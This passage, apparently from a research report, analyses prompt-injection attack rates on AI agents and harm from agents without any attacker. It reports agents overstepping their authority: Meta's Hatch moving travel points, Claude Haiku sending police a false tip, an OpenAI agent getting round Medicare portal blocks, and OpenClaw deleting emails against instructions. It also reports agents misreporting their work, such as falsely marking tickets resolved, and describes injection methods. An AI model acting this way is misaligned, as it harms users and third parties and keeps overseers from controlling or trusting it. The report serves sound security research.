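| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |

The formula overestimates every time, and the error grows with the number of attempts, probably because an average rate mixes easy scenarios with hard ones. Suppose an agent faces 20 kinds of task, and attacks succeed 10% of the time on one of them and never on the others. The average success rate is 0.5%. After 100 attempts on each kind of task, the formula predicts that the attacker will have succeeded at least once on 39% of them. The actual share is almost certainly 5%, because only one kind is vulnerable.

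The contest shows the same pattern. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios and succeeded in 13 of them. If the attempts had been spread evenly and every scenario had been equally weak, they would have succeeded in about 30. Uneven effort may explain part of the difference.

This is only partly reassuring. A thief doesn't need to break most tasks, and a average failure rate can hide a weakness in one that matters, such as paying bills. Exposure also matters. If an agent's failure rate halves but its owner trusts it more and lets it read twice as much hostile text, it is no safer overall. Dziemian and colleagues make a similar point about companies whose agents process thousands of outside items a day. Most of those items are presumably harmless, though, so exposure should be measured by the number of attacks rather than the number of emails.

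### Attackers who adapt

Testing against a fixed set of existing attacks can make any defence look better than it is. *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) found that attackers who adapt to a defence can get past many defences that almost no attacks had beaten in earlier tests. Developers have since added adaptive attackers to model training.

The Decoder describes a method in which OpenAI uses a second language model to attack its agent. The attacker proposes an injection, a simulator returns how the target agent would reason and act, and the attacker revises the injection and tries again. OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent on the attacks that worked. Even so, OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to scams on the web (ITPro's *OpenAI says prompt injection attacks are a serious threat for AI browsers*).

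Newer models have since resisted more attacks in tests. In the coding test with 200 adaptive attempts per scenario, attack success fell from 2.09% for Opus 4.8 to 0.41% for Claude Fable 5, according to Digital Applied. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks in an internal test, up from 96.23% for its predecessor.

OpenAI's internal test suggests an 18-fold fall in the failure rate, from 3.77% to 0.21%. With Gray Swan's attacks, the chance that one succeeded within 15 attempts fell only about threefold. Converting that chance to a rate per attempt barely changes the ratio, so the different measures explain little of the gap. A likelier explanation is that OpenAI uses the same family of automated attackers, GPT-Red, to train the model and to run the internal test. Astra may have learned GPT-Red's methods of attack better than people's.

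Robustness also varies within one generation. GPT-6 Sol, a sibling of Astra, resists 97.13% of indirect attacks (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*), so it fails about 14 times as often as Astra. OpenAI's Dots run on Astra, but a company that builds its own agent may choose a different model.

People are still looking for new attacks. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Gray Swan relaunched its contests in October 2026 with a focus on agents and $300,000 in prizes. The security company PromptArmor (not the filter of the same name) has built a benchmark around long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. Its *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon and calls the benchmark the only one known to achieve them. Gray Swan's 2.5% attack success rate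 for the same model contradicts that claim, and PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding such failures. But long tasks are still worth testing, because the public contest gave each agent only one turn.

### Attacks on deployed agents

Injections also work on products that people use. According to Cross, a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, could let an attacker steal data without the user doing anything. The Decoder reports that an injection also worked on Deep Research, ChatGPT's tool for long web searches, and that Germany's federal cybersecurity agency has warned about such attacks. Within days of the ChatGPT Atlas browser's release in October 2025, researchers found several serious flaws in it, including one that could be exploited with an injection. ITPro adds that analysts at Gartner, a research firm, told companies to ban AI browsers.

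These cases confirm that the danger extends beyond simulated inboxes. They are weaker evidence about crime, because a flaw that a researcher demonstrates may never have cost anyone money. Reported losses would probably be an undercount anyway, because victims can't report attacks they don't notice, and most of the contest's scenarios required the attack to stay hidden.

The contest's rates don't show how often attacks happen either. Participants saw the whole conversation and knew which tool call they needed to cause, whereas a thief usually has to guess what the user will ask and which tools the agent has. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper limit on how vulnerable an agent is in a single turn. But a thief can send the same email to a million inboxes and needs only a few agents to obey.

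### What a better model can find out

The harmful actions in the contest were always clearly against the user's wishes. Dziemian and colleagues did not vary how closely the attacker's goal resembled the user's, leaving that to later work. The falling success rates of Gray Swan's attacks are therefore good evidence that models are learning to catch what a careful assistant would catch. Optimists predicted this, and so far they have been largely right, at least about the best models.

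We can learn little from the same results about the forged bill, which may contain nothing for a model to recognise. ASPI's results suggest that some of the robustness may also come from where a text arrives rather than from what the model understands.

A more capable agent may still handle false details better, because it may look for more evidence. Given a bill with a new account number, it might search for October's payment, open the original contract or check the company's website. The impossibility argument applies only after the agent has made every check it can, and a better agent can probably make more checks. But it needs access to those records, and more access increases the damage if it fails. When an unsigned first bill arrives from a new supplier, there may be no evidence to check it against.

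A test could separate these cases by giving several generations of models matched pairs of honest and forged bills. In half of the pairs, the agent could detect the forgery by looking something up, such as an earlier payment to a different account. In the other half, nothing it could look up would reveal the forgery. The score would have to count both forged bills paid and honest bills refused. If newer models improved on the first half but stayed at chance on the second, users would gain more from banks that confirm who owns an account than from another generation of models.

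## How much harm comes without an attacker?

Even an agent that resisted every injection could harm its user. If asked to pay the latest electricity bill, it might pay one that a direct debit has already covered. Most security tests would not count this as harm, because no attacker wanted it. Several cases from 2026 suggest such harm can be serious, although most happened while companies were testing their own agents.

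### Four cases from 2026

Meta's employees found some of these problems in Hatch, a personal agent, presumably the one Meta launched in September as Muse. Kumari's *How AI agent risks are moving from developer sandboxes to consumers* cites a report by The Information that Hatch changed the password of an employee's health-tracking account without permission after accessing the employee's Gmail. According to Shopifreaks' *Meta’s internal testing of its unreleased Hatch AI agent* (2026), it also moved a tester's Chase Travel points into a Hyatt account instead of booking a hotel.

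Anthropic found one case while reviewing transcripts of its own tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 was instructed to perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved homicide, it sent the Philadelphia police a tip saying that the sender recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the instructions ruled out logging in or sharing personal information but included nothing about submitting forms. The police system flagged the tip as spam.

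In June, an OpenAI agent breached a public statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance programme. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the agent was looking up public spending on medicines for an internal test. It reached aggregate statistics and internal file names that weren't public, but OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The portal had repeatedly blocked the agent, but it "didn't accept no for an answer", the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said in Jose and Thomas (2026), *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*. OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend".

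The fourth case happened inside Meta in March. Mann reports in *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert* that an engineer used an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's technical question, and the agent posted its answer on an internal forum without the engineer's approval. The answer was wrong, and a colleague who acted on it exposed sensitive company and user data for almost two hours to engineers who weren't authorised to see it.

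| Request | Access the agent had | What it did | What the instructions apparently left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book a hotel | The tester's travel-points account | Moved the points elsewhere | Whether it could move points |
| Perform example tasks on web pages | Public pages, including their forms | Sent the police a false tip | Whether it could submit forms |
| Look up public spending on medicines | The public part of a statistics portal | Got round blocks and opened non-public files | What to do if a site refused access |
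| Analyse a technical question | An internal forum | Posted a wrong answer | Whether it could post |

Clearer instructions would not have prevented every such case. Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026) reports that Summer Yue, Meta's director of safety and alignment, asked OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete or archive and told it to confirm before acting. It began deleting them anyway. In another of Anthropic's tests, Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final step of submitting a form. It submitted several forms because it mistook the final click for one that led to another confirmation page.

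### AM-Bench: taking information out of a task

These cases can't show how often an unstated limit leads an agent astray. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, measured this by running the same tasks with different pieces of information removed. They adapted 48 tasks from two ordinary agent benchmarks, such as setting folder permissions, scheduling a meeting and summarising sales. The full version of each task states three things:

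- the goal, meaning the result the user wants
- the context, such as which files or sources to use
- the constraints, meaning what the agent may not do or open

They then wrote six variants of each task, with one of the three either ambiguous or missing. They ran every version three times with each combination of five models (DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, and GLM-5.3) and four agent programs (Codex, NanoBot, NullClaw and OpenClaw), for a total of 48 × 7 × 20 × 3 = 20,160 runs.

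A run counted as complete if the agent produced the right result through the required steps. It counted as compliant if the agent followed the constraints in the full version, including any missing from the agent's own version. A successful run had to be both complete and compliant. The last column shows the share of runs in which the agent asked for information or permission.

| Version of the task | Complete | Compliant | Successful | Asked |
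|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

Agents asked least often about constraints, even though asking about them would have prevented the most violations. This is probably because an agent can finish a task without noticing that a constraint is missing, while a missing goal soon leaves it stuck and gives it a reason to ask.

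The user might not notice either. In one task, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote a report on a website's access logs 12 times, six with the full instructions and six with ambiguous constraints. All 12 reports were identical, but the agent had broken the access rules in five of the runs.

The 4.7% figure overstates how badly agents behave. An agent can hardly follow a rule it was never given, and some variants encouraged the violation. In the scheduling task, the full version forbids the agent from opening a "validation packet", and the tool's description warns that the packet exposes protected credentials. The version with missing constraints omits both the ban and the warning and tells the agent to use any validation material that appears useful, so most users would say that an agent that opens the packet is following instructions.

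The 46.6% for ambiguous constraints is more informative, because that version of the scheduling task still forbids the agent to retrieve clearly secret material. But Huang and colleagues rewrote the tool's description in this version too, so that the packet appeared to be part of submitting the work. The fall from 98.7% therefore reflects misleading tool descriptions as well as vague requests. An agent would probably do better if its tool descriptions were accurate about secrets.

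How often agents asked depended heavily on the program around the model. Averaged over the six variants, agents asked in 26.6% of runs in NullClaw and in 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three programs. When constraints were missing, DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 25.7% of runs in NullClaw but never in OpenClaw. NullClaw didn't have this effect on every model, since GPT-5.6 Luna asked in only 0.7% of runs under the same conditions.

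Nobody answered the agents' questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped. They assumed that every run in which an agent asked a question would have gone as well as the same agent's runs on the full version. Compliance with missing constraints would then have risen only from 4.7% to 9.4%, because so few agents asked. Agents' questions are therefore a weak safeguard when the user forgets to mention a limit.

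### What users complain about

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, looked at what users said they had expected, whereas Huang and colleagues decided for themselves what each user wanted. Mittal, Neville and colleagues collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026, and searched them for "delegation failures", in which an agent carried out a task in a way its user hadn't expected. They excluded cases where the agent wasn't capable of the work.

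They drafted categories by reading 120 such posts, then had a language model search larger samples for anything missing, which added six more. A classifier found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. Against human labels, about 95% of its classifications were correct, but it missed about a third of the failures. The final taxonomy has 23 categories in seven groups:

| Group | Share of failures | Typical complaint |
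|---|---|---|
| Termination and resources | 29.0% | The agent ran on long after it had stopped making progress |
| Adherence | 26.8% | It ignored an instruction or departed from an approved plan |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | It reported work that it hadn't done |
| Autonomy boundaries | 15.7% | It went beyond the task, or took a serious step without asking |
| Social norms | 6.8% | It sounded surer than it should have, or flattered the user |
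| Exposure of information | 2.5% | It gave out other customers' names and bookings |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | It marked support tickets as resolved before anyone had confirmed a fix |

In many of the complaints, the agent failed to do what people would expect of a competent colleague. One user wanted only advice, but the agent began rewriting the text. Another remarked that a human co-developer would have paused and asked. Users complained of 276 failures in which an agent took a serious step without asking, over three times the 81 in which it asked when it should have carried on. This supports the preference of students in the OpenClaw study, who wanted an agent to check before sending an email.

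Unstated limits explain only some of these failures. Reddit users complained slightly more often that an agent had broken an explicit instruction (863 complaints) than that it had gone beyond the task or failed to ask (774 together). But Reddit posts are a poor guide to how common each failure is, because people post about what annoys or surprises them. Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users of agents and found no relation between how often a failure appeared on Reddit and how many of those users had experienced it.

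Each participant in the survey read short scenarios about five of the 23 categories of failure. Participants rated exposing information and bypassing security controls as the most serious. Only one of the 14 people asked about exposing information had experienced it, and five of the 17 asked about bypassing security controls had. Both failures may be rare, but some participants may have experienced them without knowing. Participants expected more serious failures to be harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61 across the categories). Most participants were software engineers or researchers, and other users would probably notice less.

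### Why defences against injection miss these cases

Filtering out hostile text doesn't help when there is none, as was apparently true in these cases. Training a model to ignore strangers' commands doesn't help either if the only commands came from the user. In the hotel booking, the agent also had legitimate access to the points, so the travel company would have received a valid request from a valid account.

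Valid credentials don't always mean permission. In another of Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos 5 had to identify the place shown in a photo. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* explains that the model couldn't click on a government property map as a person could, so it found access tokens and queried the map's server directly. The tokens worked because the website sends them to every visitor's browser, but people normally pay for the data the model obtained with them.

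The Medicare breach is different because the agent had no credentials for the non-public files, only the portal access any visitor has. Ordinary security should have stopped the agent, and the portal's blocks did at first. Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach.

Defences that limit an agent's actions can prevent harm even without an attacker. A rule allowing an agent to read web pages but not submit forms would have prevented the false tip. An attack success rate does not measure this benefit.

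### Security failure or reliability failure?

What people call these cases affects who has to report them and who has to fix them. After the incident in March, a Meta spokesperson blamed human error. The spokesperson said in Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* that the agent had only answered a question and that the engineer who followed the answer should have checked it. On this account, the agent was unreliable, like a manual with a mistake in it.

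An agent's own mistakes should be counted separately from failures caused by attackers. If an agent oversteps by mistake in 1% of tasks, it will probably keep doing so in about 1% of similar tasks. But if it obeys an attacker in 1% of situations, attackers will try to create those situations. A company can plan for mistakes much as it plans for typing errors, but it can't safely plan for attacks this way. Counting every mistake as a security failure would also make attack success rates hard to interpret.

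Security also covers harm that nobody intended. Meta rated the incident at the second-highest level on its scale for security incidents because people could see data they had no right to see, and the lack of intent did not protect the affected users. In Hardy's story of the confused deputy, the compiler would have overwritten the billing records whether the customer named that file maliciously or by accident.

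Outsiders may also see little difference between unintended harm and an attack. Anthropic called its agents' actions on government websites unintended and said they had minimal impact. According to Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, the White House described the same events as "unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems". Australia's government is considering whether the Medicare breach was a crime.

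An incident can be both an alignment failure and a security failure. OpenAI concluded that its agents' July breach of the AI company Hugging Face was as much a failure of alignment as of security (CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*). Both labels can also apply under Siu and colleagues' first definition, by which an action that doesn't serve the user's task is insecure, whoever prompted it.

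Whether the agent exceeded its authority is probably the most useful test for separating security failures from mere reliability failures. An agent that pays the wrong one of three honest bills has used its authority badly, which is a reliability failure. Moving travel points or opening non-public files goes beyond the agent's authority, so it is also a security failure, even if poor judgement caused it. The distinction is less clear when the user never stated the limit, because people may honestly disagree about where the agent's authority ended.

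Anthropic has moved some tests offline, restricted the tools its models use to reach the internet, and built software to detect and block similar behaviour. A security team would have recommended much the same after an attack, so the label seems to have made little difference to the remedy.

### The hotel booking under the four views

The travel points case is useful for comparing the four views because we know what was requested. Nobody has tested this case, so we can only infer what would have happened under each view.

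Under the first view, instructions come only from the user, and here they apparently did, so filters and training against injections would have changed nothing. A system like Progent might have blocked the transfer if the rules it wrote for "book a hotel" did not allow transfers. But people do move card points to a hotel chain to pay for a room, so the rules might well have allowed it. ROPE would have checked where the destination account came from, and would presumably have accepted a Hyatt account in the tester's records.

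The second view addresses the right question: whether a request to book a hotel covers moving the points. ARGUS might have inferred from the request a limit that ruled out the transfer. But a language model would have inferred that limit from the same few words the agent misjudged, so it could have made the same mistake.

Under the third view, the agent might have had permission to see the points but not to move them, or the travel company might have held any transfer for a day. Either would have worked regardless of why the agent tried to move the points. A hold seems better, because a tester who wanted to pay with points would need an agent that could spend them.

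The fourth view works best here. The tester knew what they wanted, so they could easily have judged a prompt showing that the points were about to leave the account with no room booked. A forged bill is much harder to judge, because the user may not know the supplier's real account number. The program around the agent would have to show the prompt, and outsiders must not be able to answer it. Letting the agent decide whether to ask would be risky, because Hatch also sent an email that it had been told to get approved first, and the agents in AM-Bench rarely asked about limits.

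Hatch was also vulnerable to outsiders. Moxie Marlinspike, who created the messaging app Signal, got it to reveal a password just by emailing an account it could access. One round of testing produced harm both with and without an attacker, and a user would need protection from both.

### What would show which source of harm is larger

The incidents made public so far can't show how much harm comes without an attacker. OpenAI found the Medicare breach while searching its own records for misaligned behaviour, and a search like that will mostly find agents acting without an attacker. Successful attacks are often hidden, so a victim may see only that the agent did something odd and report it as the agent's mistake.

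Disclosure has also been slow and selective. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that OpenAI noticed the breach in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the agent first got in. In another case, outside researchers found about 17,000 posts that OpenAI's agents had made on a dormant German wiki, and OpenAI then acknowledged that it hadn't disclosed the episode (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). OpenAI has since published a framework for reporting such behaviour, but the framework puts cases that affect other organisations on its slowest track.

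A few figures come with a known total. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for tests in which its models had reached the open internet by mistake, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that under 0.01% of the model's outputs involved getting round a restriction. Because an agent may produce a hundred outputs in one task, up to 1% of such tasks could be affected. Neither figure comes with a matching count of attacks.

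A better study would take a random sample of tasks from agents in everyday use and list every state-changing action. Users would mark the actions they would have refused and describe the harm each one caused. For each marked action, investigators would search everything the agent had read beforehand for planted text. If they found some, they could rerun the task several times without it. If the agent still took the action in most of the reruns, it probably would have done so without an attacker.

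The study would have to measure losses as well as count cases. Suppose that a share *q* of tasks contains hostile text, that such text succeeds with probability *a*, and that a successful attack costs *L_a* on average. Suppose also that the agent oversteps unprompted in a share *e* of tasks, at an average cost of *L_e*. Attacks then cause the greater loss if

*q* × *a* × *L_a* > *e* × *L_e*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one task in 10,000 contains hostile text, 2% of those attacks succeed, and the agent oversteps without being attacked in one task in 1,000. A million tasks would then produce two successful attacks and 1,000 unprompted mistakes. If a mistake cost $10 on average, attacks and mistakes would cause equal losses when each successful attack cost $5,000. A loss that large is quite possible, because a thief takes as much as they can, while a mistake usually involves an ordinary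 amount.

Published tests give estimates of *a* for many agents, and AM-Bench roughly shows how *e* changes with the wording of a request. The least known figure is *q*, the share of real tasks that contain an attack. It is also the most likely to change, because attackers will send more hostile text if agents with bank accounts turn out to be profitable targets.
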